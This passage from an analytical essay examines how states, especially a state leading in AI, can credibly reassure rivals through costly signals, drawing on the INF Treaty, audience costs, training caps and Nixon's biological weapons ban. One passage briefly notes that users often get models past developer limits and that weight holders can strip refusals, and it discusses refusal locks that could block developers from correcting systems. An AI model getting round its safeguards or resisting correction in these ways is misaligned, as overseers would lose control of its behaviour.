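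Yoder and Haynes found this pattern in a laboratory experiment. When the first round was worth a fifth as much as the second, fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative moves came from security-seeking players. When the first round was worth twice as much as the second, nearly 85 per cent did. Since roughly half of the players were security-seeking, those figures correspond to a likelihood ratio of less than 1.5 in the first case and between 5 and 6 in the second. Even the most demanding gesture would not have raised a receiver's probability that the sender was security-seeking from 0.2 to 2/3.

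To estimate the ratio, an appraiser should first consider what else an expansionist government could have done with the rival's economy, technology and domestic pressures. If the observed move was the best choice for any government in that position, the ratio is close to 1, however generous the move looked. The appraiser should then consider the same choices for a security-seeking government, allowing for its fear. If a security-seeking government would make the move 40 per cent of the time and an expansionist one 10 per cent of the time, the ratio is 40/10, or 4, and trust rises from 0.2 to 0.5 when the rival makes the move. If the rival does not make it, the ratio is 60/90, and trust should fall to about 0.14. The absence of a gesture is weak evidence of expansionism when security-seeking governments are often too frightened to make one.

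It is best for analysts to write these estimates down before the rival acts. Afterward, they can always think of a reason why an expansionist would have done the same, if they are suspicious, or would not have, if they are hopeful.

### Why reassurance is harder than showing resolve

Much of the theory of signalling in international politics concerns resolve, meaning a state's willingness to fight for something. Lessons from that work can mislead people who are trying to reassure. In coercive bargaining, as Yoder describes it, two states already know that they want the same thing, and each tries to extract concessions by appearing to care about it more than it does. In reassurance, the sender tries to persuade the receiver that their goals are compatible, so that the receiver will not oppose it. The sender is therefore tempted to understate its aims rather than exaggerate them.

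A state can bargain with a rival over one issue while unsure of the rival's intentions on another. Yoder's example is the United States and China, which bargain over Taiwan while the United States remains unsure whether China means to uphold or challenge the economic order. The receiver of a hostile act on one issue then has to judge what it reveals about the sender's intentions on others. A bargainer has reason to be honest about which issue matters most to it, since that is where it wants concessions. But a state with ambitions to hide will say that its hostile acts concern only issues that matter little to the receiver. For instance, a government that restricts chip exports may say that it objects only to military uses. That could be true, but a government that wanted to hold back its rival's whole economy would say the same thing.

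A state has a reason to reassure a rival only if the rival could otherwise hurt it, such as by forming an alliance against it or cutting off its supplies. Even then, the most ambitious states may not pretend to have limited aims, because they would rather take what they want now and accept the opposition. The states most likely to pretend are those that want enough to make deception worthwhile and can wait to get it.

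Rising states have the same reason to behave well as any weak state, and hostility now could also jeopardize their future growth. Yoder argues that these pressures made it very difficult for China to reassure the United States after the Cold War. As some observers pointed out in the early 2000s, even a China that wanted to overturn the existing order would have cooperated, because cooperation let it avoid containment and keep its economy growing.

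The two-round game shows how quickly a state's growth can make a signal uninformative. If trust stays at 0.45 but a rising expansionist expects to be strong enough by the second round to gain 3 instead of 1.5 by exploiting its rival, the smallest step that deters it rises from 0.47 to about 0.64. A security-seeking state will risk at most 0.58, so no step can distinguish it from the expansionist. This is the power-shift problem, in which the gains available to a state once it is far stronger may outweigh a commitment that is adequate today.

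Growth makes a rising state's threats more credible, though it makes its assurances less so. A rising state that is willing to fight now will be more willing later, when its chances are better, so its rival has less reason to suspect a bluff. Officials who have learned to believe a rising power's threats would be wrong to believe its assurances on the same grounds.

A government that expects its AI laboratories to overtake its rival's in two years has a strong motive to act modestly until then. Restraint is better evidence of a state's intentions when the state is already ahead and could use its lead, particularly if it doubts that the lead will last.

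### Gorbachev's arms cuts

Kydd applied his model to Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, when trust between the superpowers was very low. His later book follows a series of moves: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, Gorbachev's promise of large military cuts in a speech to the United Nations in December 1988, and the "Sinatra Doctrine", under which Moscow let its Eastern European allies go their own way. Kydd considers the INF Treaty the first important costly signal of the period, but other scholars think Gorbachev's domestic reforms had already begun to build trust.

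Ronald Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF treaty on 8 December 1987. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) calls it the most dramatic nuclear arms reduction treaty of the Cold War. The terms favoured the West. Bershidsky (2018) reports that it eliminated 1,752 Soviet missiles, including the SS-20s aimed at America's European allies, and 859 less powerful American ones. Stephen Sestanovich, who worked on Reagan's National Security Council, considers it the most one-sidedly good arms-control agreement any American president has signed. Savranskaya and Blanton point out in *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* that Moscow also gave up some of its military's most advanced systems, including the Oka missile, which NATO called the SS-23.

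The treaty resembles the middle-sized first step in Kydd's game. A Soviet leadership that hoped to intimidate Western Europe would have lost some of the weapons best suited to doing so, while one that wanted only to deter an attack could still do that with its long-range nuclear forces, even if it had misjudged Reagan. The later troop cuts and loosening of control over Eastern Europe put much more at risk.

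Mearsheimer's objection about Soviet collapse implies that an expansionist in Gorbachev's position would have made the same cuts. It also undermines a common defense of the case, which relies on the number of concessions. Three independent gestures with a ratio of 2 each would have a combined ratio of 8, enough to raise trust from 0.2 to 2/3. But these gestures were not independent if economic weakness could have produced them all. Suppose an analyst in 1989 saw a one-in-four chance that weakness would have forced even an expansionist government to make the whole series. The combined ratio could then not exceed 4, however long the series became, and trust could rise to at most 0.5. To reach 2/3, the analyst would have to put that chance at one in eight or less.

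The best reply is that weakness explains why Moscow retrenched but not how it did so. An expansionist state short of money could have scrapped old equipment, demanded equal cuts from the West or shrunk its forces in Asia while holding on to Eastern Europe. It would have had little reason to give up twice as many missiles as the other side, or to include modern ones. An opinion article in The Moscow Times (2018) likewise grants that Gorbachev was increasingly desperate about the economy but maintains that the treaties reflected an aim he shared with Reagan. The article offers no way to separate the two influences, and a sceptic would dispute that the aim was shared.

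In *Getting Your Message Across*, Bowen (2021) examines nine attempts by Moscow to reassure Washington and finds that costs alone do not explain which ones American policymakers believed. He judges that they misread the Soviet troop reduction of 1956 and read the 1988 reduction correctly. In his account, policymakers believe a signal when the leader sending it risks his own position by acting against a powerful group at home, such as the military. Giving up the military's most advanced missiles looks more like such a signal than like a response to economic need, since a leader who only wanted to save money would probably have chosen cuts that his generals minded less.

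On balance, Gorbachev's concessions were good evidence that he did not want to dominate Europe. The lopsided terms of the INF Treaty, which Soviet weakness explains least well, came early. The concessions were much poorer evidence of what a recovered Russia would want under another leader. American officials could respond without completely settling either question, because scrapping missiles and withdrawing tank divisions also reduced the harm that misjudging Gorbachev could do. A pause in training AI models gives a rival much less of this protection, since the state that pauses keeps its chips, data and engineers.

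## Choosing what kind of cost to bear

A state that pauses its training runs can restart them, so its rival needs to know what restarting would cost. The progress the state has already lost gives it no reason to keep waiting. By contrast, a promise that would bring down the government if broken costs nothing at first but may hold for years. The rival should therefore consider when the state bears the cost and whether its later conduct changes that cost, as well as how large the cost is. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) uses the first two features to sort costs into four kinds.

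### Four kinds of cost

A state that ties its hands incurs a cost later, and only if it breaks its word. It incurs sunk costs at once and installment costs in the future. It bears both whatever it does, and cannot recover either. A state also incurs reducible costs at once, but it recovers some or all of them if it keeps its word.

Quek developed the classification for threats. If the United States builds a nuclear base in a country it has promised to defend, construction is a sunk cost and maintenance is an installment cost. Bomb shelters are a reducible cost, because they make a war less damaging for a state if it carries out its threat to fight.

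Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the four kinds to AI in a 2023 brief for CSET. One of their examples of tying hands is a public commitment to test and evaluate AI models. They treat large investments in testing facilities as sunk costs, and long-running systems for tracking the use of AI chips in data centres as installment costs. Their examples of reducible costs include investment in more interpretable models, meaning models whose workings people can inspect.

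That last example is doubtful as reassurance. A government may recover its investment in interpretable models because they are more reliable, but this is true of an expansionist government as well as a security-seeking one. A reducible cost can reassure a rival only if the state recovers it by keeping its promise and loses it by breaking that promise.

Most real moves combine several kinds of cost. A government that opens a testing centre sinks the price of the building and takes on a yearly bill for staff. If it also promises publicly that no model will be released without passing the centre's tests, it ties its hands. An appraiser should assess these parts separately, since each gives the government a different reason to behave well. The yearly bill deserves particular suspicion because, as Quek points out, some installments are themselves promises, which the state may stop paying. If a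 later government could close a chip-tracking office with one budget vote, a rival should count only the payments it expects that government to make.

In December 2017, Quek tested how 1,707 American adults judge the four kinds of cost. Each participant read about a country that threatened to go to war over a piece of territory and had attached a cost of 0, 2 or 10 to the threat, where 10 meant extremely costly. The table shows participants' average rating of how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

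| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

A small cost made the threat more credible only if it was reducible, and even a large installment cost had no clear advantage over no cost. Comparing rows is risky, though. Nothing was at stake in any version with a cost of 0, yet those averages range from 3.11 to 4.45, so the wording alone seems to have moved the answers by more than a point. The results also may not apply to reassurance, because the participants were judging threats. Someone who believes that a country will fight to get its money back may not believe that it would pass up a conquest for the same reason.

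### Audience costs

A government usually ties its hands by making a public promise, so that voters or other states will punish it if it breaks its word. Scholars call this punishment audience costs. Such a promise is an attractive way to reassure rivals because a government that keeps it avoids the punishment.

Audience costs seem to work better for threats than for assurances. A leader who backs down from a threat looks weak, but one who breaks a promise of restraint to seize an advantage over a rival may look strong. Yoder argues that publics tend to value a reputation for resolve and are unlikely to punish a leader for taking back a concession to an adversary. He cites experiments in which leaders faced weaker audience costs for breaking assurances than for backing down from threats, or none at all. However, at least one survey experiment has concluded that audience costs can make assurances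 credible.

Foreign audiences are not much more dependable. Allies might punish a state that breaks its word, but Yoder notes that this works only if they matter to the state, are able to leave it, and disapprove of what it did. An American ally that fears China is unlikely to abandon the United States for dropping a promise of restraint towards Beijing. Kydd has suggested that leaders could bind themselves more firmly by publicly supporting a pacifist ideology. Yoder objects that this would also constrain them against hostile third parties, which may be too dangerous even for a peaceful state.

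### Reassurance from a state that expects to dominate

If AI gave one state overwhelming power, that state might no longer care what any audience thought. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, L. C. R. Patell and O. E. Guest ask how the United States could show that it would not use such power to threaten another country's survival (which they call "trampling"). They want to make a frightened rival less likely to attack first.

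In their game, A is the state that will become dominant and B is its rival. A knows whether it is security-seeking or expansionist, but B does not. The moves are as follows:

1. A chooses how large a cost to take on.
2. B sees A's choice and decides whether to start a preventive war, which costs each side c.
3. If B holds back, A becomes dominant and decides whether to trample B. Trampling costs B an amount L, which is larger than c. It is worth G to an expansionist A and nothing to a security-seeking one. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

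The paper solves the game without numbers, but the results are easier to follow with the illustrative values c = 3, L = 10 and G = 20. If A takes on no cost and B's trust is p, B expects to lose (1 − p)L by waiting. B holds back only if this loss is no more than c, so its trust must be at least 1 − c/L, which is 0.7 here.

Sunk costs can't help A reassure B. A security-seeking A will pay at most 3 to avoid a war, since it would lose 3 by fighting. An expansionist A will pay up to 23, because it also gains the chance to trample B. Any sum large enough to deter an expansionist A is therefore far more than a security-seeking A would pay. This is a more extreme form of the problem with burning money. Installment costs fail in the same way, because A owes them whether or not it tramples B.

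Tying hands and reducible costs can both prevent the war by making A lose something if it tramples B. With tied hands, A incurs a penalty, and with reducible costs, it forfeits a deposit. If the loss is at least 20, even an expansionist A prefers to leave B alone, so B has no reason to attack. If the loss is only 5, an expansionist A will accept it, wait until it is dominant, and then trample B for a net gain of 15.

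When the cost is high enough, both types of A accept it, so B learns nothing about which type it faces. B is safe because A's incentives have changed, even though B trusts A no more than before. The cost is useful here because it makes A's intentions matter less, whereas much of the literature treats a costly signal as a way of revealing intentions.

A separating signal is possible only in the odd case where the expansionist is so afraid of leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because B might catch up, that it would rather fight now than be bound later. For a tied-hands signal to separate, the expansionist must see leaving its advantage unused as at least as bad as the war, and the penalty must be at least G + c, or 23.

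In the reducible-cost version, A forfeits its deposit if B attacks despite it, so an honest A that fails to convince B is attacked and also loses its deposit. A real agreement should return the deposit to A if B strikes first, which would be fairer and safer for A to accept.

### Power shifts and type shifts

A must stand to lose more than it would gain from trampling at the moment when it is dominant, which is why the power-shift problem is so serious for AI. Suppose A deposits assets worth 5 per cent of its economy, and AI then makes that economy ten times larger. The deposit is now worth half a per cent of the economy, while the gain from dominance may have grown. Audience costs could shrink too, if A no longer needs trading partners or allies. Patell and Guest think that A would still lose something by trampling, since a country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant,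 but they doubt that this would be enough.

The type-shift problem concerns who will make the decision. An election may bring in leaders with different aims, and the existing leaders may become more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. In an appendix, Patell and Guest suppose that B is sure A is security-seeking today but sees some chance that A will become expansionist before it is dominant. B holds back only if that chance is at most c/L, or 0.3 with the numbers above. If each change of leadership carried a 15 per cent risk of such a turn, B would still hold back if it expected two changes, when the total risk would be about 28 per cent, but not if it expected three, when the risk would be about 39 per cent.

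If the penalty is at least G, an expansionist A leaves B alone, whether it was expansionist from the start or became so later. In that case, the model does not support the appendix's claim that a change of type makes tied hands fail. A change of type harms B when B is relying on what it learned about the old leaders, or when the new leaders want dominance so much that the penalty no longer deters them. A cost that would restrain any plausible leader therefore protects B against such a change much better than one that reveals the present leader's character.

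Public promises rarely meet that standard. A successor may face little penalty for breaking a predecessor's promise. According to Yoder, Fearon thinks leaders can tie their hands more effectively in a short crisis than in a long rivalry, partly for this reason.

### Removing the option

A could try to make trampling impossible instead of attaching a penalty to it. Patell and Guest call such a step a foreclosure guarantee. If B fully believed the guarantee, B would not have to worry about how strong A became or who governed A.

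For AI, the guarantee could be that A's systems lack certain abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, or that they refuse to use them, even when the government operating them asks. Developers cannot reliably provide either guarantee. Dangerous abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to suppress them deliberately. Users have often persuaded models to do things their developers tried to prevent. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can also remove its refusals cheaply.

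B would then have to confirm that the systems it knows about are safe and that A has no secret ones. Even if B could do both, A's systems might help invent some other technology that A could use against B, or help build a successor without the limits. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on any successor that lacks those limits. They warn that such a permanent limit could stop developers from correcting a dangerous system, and that someone could use the same technique to lock in bad principles.

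They also sketch three devices that might make restraint more credible but that no government is likely to accept soon.

The most familiar option is escrow, a large reducible cost. A would hand valuable assets to a third party and lose them if it trampled B. If the third party had to return them on a fixed date, A could wait until then and attack, so it would be better to use assets that A can benefit from while someone else holds them. Patell and Guest suggest AI chips. A could house many of them in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them if A broke its commitment. The chips would have to be worth more to A than dominance, which is a demanding condition, and A must be unable to take them back by force. If the host could destroy them quickly, A would have to strike the host and B at the same moment. Chips also go out of date, so A would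 have to keep sending new ones, and a later government could stop doing so.

An active shield is a weapons system that can fire only in response to an attack. The idea comes from Eric Drexler's 1987 book on nanotechnology. B would need to know that the weapons had this limit, that A could not remove it, and that A was not building others without it. The shields would have to make up a large part of A's arsenal, since A could otherwise attack with the rest. They would also have to resist deception from both sides, since A might fake an attack on itself to unlock them and B might hide a real one to keep them locked. A simpler limit would be easier to trust. For example, a missile that switches itself off when it enters B's airspace needs to detect only its location, not who started the war. The nearest precedent is the locks that prevent anyone from firing nuclear weapons without authorisation,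 but those restrain individuals and leave the state free to fire.

Automatic degradation would punish A for striking first by locking or destroying some of its important assets. For example, it might cut the power to A's military data centres. This would tie A's hands without relying on an audience. Patell and Guest compare it to the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which United Nations sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The device would need a trigger that B could not set off with false evidence, since a mistake could disarm an innocent A. An override would reduce that danger, but a dominant A might use it to escape the punishment. The scheme would also work only if A could not build new systems outside it.

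Under any of these devices, a state would give up some control over its own defence. Patell and Guest say it is far from obvious that the United States should accept this loss, and they offer the devices for situations where preventive war seems a serious danger.

### If dominance is uncertain

Patell and Guest conclude that credible restraint is very hard to achieve if B is confident that A will become dominant and will want to trample it, though it might be possible with a great deal of policy effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful if B is unsure whether AI can bring such dominance, or whether the United States is on course to achieve it or would abuse it. If B expects to catch up eventually, A's restraint only has to last until then.

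A small change to the game supports them, up to a point. Let q be the chance that A becomes dominant. B now holds back if

q(1 − p)L ≤ c

With the earlier numbers, B needs trust of 0.7 if A's dominance is certain, but only 0.25 if the chance of it is 40 per cent. This uncertainty does not make A's commitments any more binding. The penalty needed to restrain an expansionist A is still 20, because A decides whether to trample B only once it is dominant. If AI develops as A hopes, the uncertainty will disappear, and B will need more trust just when A has more to gain from betraying it.

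A's own gestures could speed this up. Patell and Guest note that new rules for secret weapons programmes that use AI might lead a rival to expect such weapons. If the rules led B to raise its estimate of q from 0.4 to 0.6, the trust B needed would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. The gesture would then leave A better off only if it raised B's trust by more than 0.25.

The trust B needs in order to wait also depends on its options for stopping A. If its only option were a nuclear war almost as bad as being trampled, B would wait even with little trust. If it could stop A by sabotaging data centres, losing 0.5 in the process, it would need trust of 0.95 to wait. The paper concentrates on preventive war, but a government is probably more likely to be tempted by forms of prevention that are less harmful to itself.

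Small penalties can achieve more than the game implies. Every expansionist in the game gains the same amount from trampling, so a penalty of less than 20 deters none of them. Suppose instead that the gain is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 20. A penalty of 5 would then deter a quarter of expansionists. If B's trust were 0.6, B would put the chance that A would trample it at 0.3 instead of 0.4, which is just low enough for B to hold back even if A's dominance were certain. This is a good argument for combining several measures that would each be inadequate alone, as Patell and Guest propose.

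In the game, an expansionist A also has nothing to take before it becomes dominant, so it loses nothing by behaving well until then. This assumption fits Yoder's account of rising states, but not a state that already has a lead it could exploit. Such a state gives up a real gain by holding back, as the pretender does in Kydd's two-round game. The finding that no sunk cost can reveal A's intentions is therefore strongest for a state that is sure of its future dominance, and much weaker for one whose best opportunity may be now.

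All these results concern whether a state wants dominance. A cost that doesn't help answer that question may still reduce doubt about whether a government fears AI or can control its firms. The table matches each kind of cost to the doubt it is best suited to settle.

| Kind of cost | Doubt it can settle | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Whether leaders will keep a promise while others can still punish them | The audience approves of the breach, or the state becomes too strong to punish |
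| Sunk | Whether a government takes the dangers of AI seriously | An expansionist will pay as much or more to be trusted |
| Installment | Whether a government can supervise its firms and is still willing to pay for it | A later government stops paying, or growth makes the payments trivial |
| Reducible | Whether a state will still have reason to hold back when it is stronger | The deposit is worth less than dominance, or the state takes it back by force |
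| Foreclosure guarantee | Whether a state would be able to trample its rival at all | The rival cannot rule out secret systems, removed limits or unrestricted successors |

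## Unilateral restraint in AI development

A state can give up something its rival fears without waiting for an agreement. There appears to be no public record of a government capping or delaying frontier AI development to reassure a rival, though a government could have done so and told only its rival. A company's voluntary pause would not count, and neither do chip export controls, which restrict the rival rather than the state that imposes them. Anyone designing such restraint therefore has to rely on reasoning and on older cases involving nuclear and biological weapons.

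Any proposal for unilateral restraint raises the questions of what an expansionist state would lose by adopting it, what a security-seeking state would risk, whether the rival could see it, and how fast the adopting state could reverse it.

### Capping or delaying training runs

Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. A government could forbid runs above a certain size, or forbid them until a certain date.

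An expansionist state sacrifices something only if the limit is below what it would otherwise have done. A government whose firms plan a training run of 10²⁸ operations gives up nothing by capping runs at twice that. Even a cap below the planned size may be a smaller sacrifice than it appears, because firms can use the same chips for smaller runs or for experiments that make later training more efficient. A state could come out of a six-month pause with better methods and more chips, and then make up much of the lost time. A rival should therefore ask how the chips are being used during the pause. A limit on all AI research would set an expansionist state back further, but it would do the same to a security-seeking state, and the rival would find it harder to check.

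Satellites can show a large data centre and its cooling equipment, but not what its chips are computing. Without some further openness, a rival has to take this most important fact on trust.

If a state pauses AI development but keeps its chips and staff in place, its engineers can restart within days. This protects a security-seeking state if its rival keeps racing, but it also gives the rival little assurance that the pause will last into next year.

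### Keeping AI out of military roles

A security-seeking state gives up little by banning AI systems from deciding to launch nuclear weapons, and it may want the ban whatever its rival does. An expansionist state also wants to avoid accidental nuclear war, so it would probably adopt the same ban. The likelihood ratio is then close to 1, and the ban is better evidence that a government fears AI accidents than that it has given up on dominance.

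An expansionist state would lose more than a security-seeking one from a ban on using AI to track a rival's missile submarines or plan a disarming strike. The security-seeking state would still take a risk by accepting such a ban, because some of the same work helps it defend itself. The rival would also struggle to verify either ban. It could read published doctrine and watch exercises, but the software runs on secret command systems, and a government could change it quickly.

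*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could revise the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, or formally adopt a policy against first strikes, meaning attacks designed to prevent retaliation. A revised directive might lead rivals to expect new AI capabilities, as might new rules for secret weapons programmes.

### Rules for a state that gets ahead

Most of the near-term measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* concern how the United States would use a decisive lead. The paper does not address whether the country should pursue one. The table applies the four questions to these measures, and its entries are rough judgements.

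| Measure | What an expansionist would lose | What a security-seeking state would risk | What the rival could see | Speed of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty in the model's specification | Little, if it keeps an unrestricted model | Refusals during a legitimate defence | The published text, but not the models in military use | Days or weeks |
| Hardware limits | Abilities it needs for an attack, unless it has other chips | Useful research and some defences | The limits, if it can inspect the chips | Slow, if it needs new chips |
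| Personnel rules | Its preferred commanders | A narrower choice of officials | Careers and public statements | A day |
| Internal-use procedures | Some speed and secrecy | Delay in an emergency | The rules, but not whether officials follow them | Weeks, or at once in secret |
| War-powers limits | Surprise, and the president's freedom to act alone | Delay in answering a threat | Laws and votes, but not covert operations | Months or years |

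A model specification is a document that describes how a developer's AI system should behave. The United States has already pledged to respect other countries' sovereignty in the United Nations Charter and the Shanghai Communiqué with China, and developers could write the same principle into their specifications. Patell and Guest think this would be a signal even if Americans could easily get around it. That seems generous, since an expansionist government could publish the same text and train a second model without it.

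The proposed internal procedures address part of this weakness. The government would audit any removal of the safeguards, let as few people as possible use models without them, and change the specification only through a public process. It could also pay researchers to make models follow their specifications more reliably, but governments and developers want that anyway, so the spending would reveal little about its intentions.

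Hardware limits would be harder to evade. Researchers have proposed "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", mechanisms on AI chips that would restrict what the chips can be used for. The technology may take several years to develop.

Personnel rules would favour officials with a record of caring about sovereignty, especially for posts overseeing Special Access Programs, which protect the Pentagon's most secret weapons. A president could replace these officials quickly. The Pentagon could also give up "waived" status for AI-derived weapons, which lets the Secretary of Defense omit information from reports and share it with only a few people in Congress.

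War-powers limits look the most promising of these measures because a president cannot repeal a law alone. At present, presidents sometimes use limited force without asking Congress first, then report within 48 hours and stop within 60 days. American officials have also argued that some operations fall outside the rules. For example, they argued that the 2011 air strikes in Libya were not "hostilities" and that the 2018 strikes in Syria were not war in the constitutional sense.

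A new law would need careful drafting. The War Powers Consultation Act of 2014, which Congress never passed, would have covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected by the president to last, more than a week. A first strike by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. Covert action leaves another gap, because a president who gives no advance notice need only inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion". Patell and Guest suggest a fixed deadline instead. Even then, the law would reassure a rival only if the rival believed that Congress would object to a strike that looked likely to succeed.

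### Graduated reciprocation

In 1962 the psychologist Charles Osgood published *An Alternative to War or Surrender*, which proposed a way for rivals who distrust each other to begin cooperating. He called it Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-Reduction, or GRIT. A state announces a conciliatory step before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy, and invites its rival to reciprocate in some form. It continues the policy for a considerable time even if the rival does not respond at once or relations worsen elsewhere. The state can take a larger step if the rival responds and stop if it never does. Each step had to be small and reversible enough not to endanger American security, according to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*.

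Announcing restraint in advance makes it harder for the rival to mistake it for a technical delay. Sustaining the restraint gives the rival's officials time to notice the offer and argue about it.

President John F. Kennedy knew Osgood's book. In a speech on 10 June 1963 he announced that the United States was stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and would not resume them unless another country did. According to The Diplomat's *Strategic reassurance an important agenda* (2014), two Soviet newspapers with a combined circulation of 10 million printed the speech in full, Moscow stopped jamming a broadcast of it, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev matched the step. That August the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning all but underground tests.

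Atmospheric tests suited this approach because other countries could detect them from far away and the United States could go on testing underground. But an expansionist government with no urgent need for atmospheric tests could have made the same offer. Kennedy's offer probably did more to start an exchange than to reveal what he wanted.

The main difficulty with Osgood's advice is that, in Kydd's two-round game, an expansionist imitates any first step that requires too little sacrifice. A series that starts with small steps avoids this problem only if later steps become large enough that an expansionist would rather stop imitating them.

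### A hypothetical training cap

All the dates and figures in this example are invented. In January 2027 State A finishes a training run of 2 × 10²⁷ operations. State B is about eight months behind, so it should finish a run of that size in September. A's firms plan to start a run of 10²⁸ operations on 1 March, at a data centre that performs 10²¹ operations a second. The run would take 116 days and end on 25 June.

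On 25 January, A announces the following plan:

1. From 1 March to 31 May, nobody in A will carry out a run larger than 2 × 10²⁷ operations. A invites B to adopt the same cap by 31 May and to propose a way of checking it.
2. If B agrees, both keep the cap until 30 November.
3. If B has not agreed by 31 May, A's cap ends that day. If B agrees and A later finds that B has begun a larger run, A ends its own cap with a week's notice. A quarrel over trade or territory does not end it.

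If B ignores the offer, A starts its run on 1 June and finishes on 25 September. The three-month delay shrinks A's lead from about eight months to five.

Suppose B's trust in A starts at 0.2, and B thinks a security-seeking A would take the first step 60 per cent of the time and an expansionist A 30 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 2, so B's trust rises to 0.33 if A takes the step. That just reaches the trust threshold for a proposal with k = 0.25 and e = 0.5 but is far below the 0.67 required when k = 1. At this point A should therefore ask B only for something that carries little exposure.

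The cap meets that condition because B can't exceed it before September anyway. For the same reason, A should learn almost nothing from B's agreement in May. B's behaviour in the autumn, when it could do a larger run, would be much better evidence.

Keeping the cap until the end of November is a more serious test of A. By then B could have caught up in the size of its largest run without breaking the cap, which is what an expansionist A would most want to prevent. Suppose that after taking the first step, a security-seeking A would keep the cap until then 80 per cent of the time and an expansionist A 20 per cent of the time. The ratio of these chances is 4, so B's trust rises from 0.33 to 0.67. B has to estimate the chances for states that have already taken the first step, because otherwise it would count the same motive twice.

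The stopping rule protects A only if A can detect a breach. If B secretly began a run of 10²⁸ operations at a data centre as fast as A's, and A took two months to notice, B would already be halfway through.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

A rival may doubt restraint even when it is real. On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate. He added toxins in February 1970, and over three years the country destroyed its entire stockpile. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* notes that the American programme had just reached fruition after 25 years.

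The Soviet Union did the opposite. Its biological weapons programme dated from the 1920s and had stagnated. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) places the decision to build a much larger one, based on genetic engineering, between 1969 and 1971. In April 1972 the Soviet government signed the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, which banned the weapons it was preparing to develop.

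Historians disagree about how far Soviet disbelief explains this. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas wrote the most detailed history of the programme. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' summary of their book, describes a covert operation in the late 1960s in which the United States falsely implied that it had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call the operation "a horrendous mistake" and think it may have reinforced the Soviet belief that the American programme had never ended. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports their view that Soviet officials appear to have made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so.

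Arab News' *Hypocrisy about biological weapons* says American double agents fed Moscow such deceptive reports during the 1970s. Reports that arrived after 1971 could have helped sustain the Soviet programme but not caused the decision to expand it. The column also says the CIA secretly kept some biological agents, including 100 grams of dried anthrax spores, until Senate hearings exposed this in 1975. This exposure also came after the decision.

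In his later paper, Zilinskas lists six factors behind the decision, and American deception is not among them. He gives a central role to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted the state to invest in modern biology and won support by promoting its military uses. Ovchinnikov's ally, General Yefim Smirnov, ran the existing programme, which some colleagues thought nuclear weapons had made unnecessary. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told them that the Americans had lied and moved their work to private companies and universities. He also suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened the doubters. If so, American restraint may have impressed some Soviet officials, who then lost the argument over the programme.

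Other factors on the list fit a government seeking an advantage. Soviet planners thought secret biological weapons might prove decisive in a war with the United States or China, and they expected to be able to hide the programme. The dispute is unlikely to end soon, because the documents remain classified and the scientists who later talked were not cleared to know about top-level decisions. Leitenberg and Zilinskas say they could not determine why the Soviet government wanted these weapons.

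Nixon's move was weaker evidence of American intentions than it looked. American officials had concluded that biological weapons were not militarily useful, and the country kept its nuclear arsenal, so even an expansionist American government might have given them up. Moscow also could not check that the work had stopped. The United States and the Soviet Union removed both on-site verification and a ban on research from a British draft of the treaty. A Soviet official who doubted Smirnov's story had little evidence against it.

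A government that caps AI training could meet the same response. It should make sure its intelligence agencies are not hinting at secret training runs, and give officials on the other side evidence to use against their own sceptics. Even these steps may not be enough if the people running the rival's laboratories want money as badly as Ovchinnikov did.

### The danger of handing the race to a rival

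Critics of a pause in AI development fear that a rival would exploit it as the Soviet Union exploited the biological weapons ban. The leading state would give up its main advantage, and the rival would praise its restraint while catching up. The United States could survive Soviet cheating because it still had nuclear weapons. A state that fell behind in AI might have no comparable safeguard if AI proved decisive. *Demonstrating Restraint* notes that a small initial lead in AI might grow into a much larger one, in which case a three-month delay could set a state back by far more than three months.

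A short pause limits the damage if the leader has time to spare. A state eight months ahead can tolerate losing three months, but a state only two months ahead would be reckless to make the same offer. It also helps to extend the pause only if the rival restrains itself. If the leader keeps its chips and engineers ready, it can resume quickly when the rival refuses or cheats.

These replies show that a pause can be safe, but a safe pause is also easier for an expansionist to imitate. If leads in AI compound, a pause long enough to reveal the leader's intentions may be too dangerous for a security-seeking leader to attempt alone. It would do better to start with limits on use, or to make its first pause conditional on the rival pausing at the same time.

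Others object on principle to making concessions to an adversary. Patell and Guest reply that the United States would be serving its own interest, since a preventive war with a powerful rival would do it enormous harm even if it won. During the Cold War, it sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a nuclear war. They acknowledge that a state able to bind itself may also come under pressure to accept less reasonable commitments. Announcing a plan with fixed limits and an end date gives the state some protection, because it has said in advance how much it is offering and what it expects in return.

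## Openness about training runs

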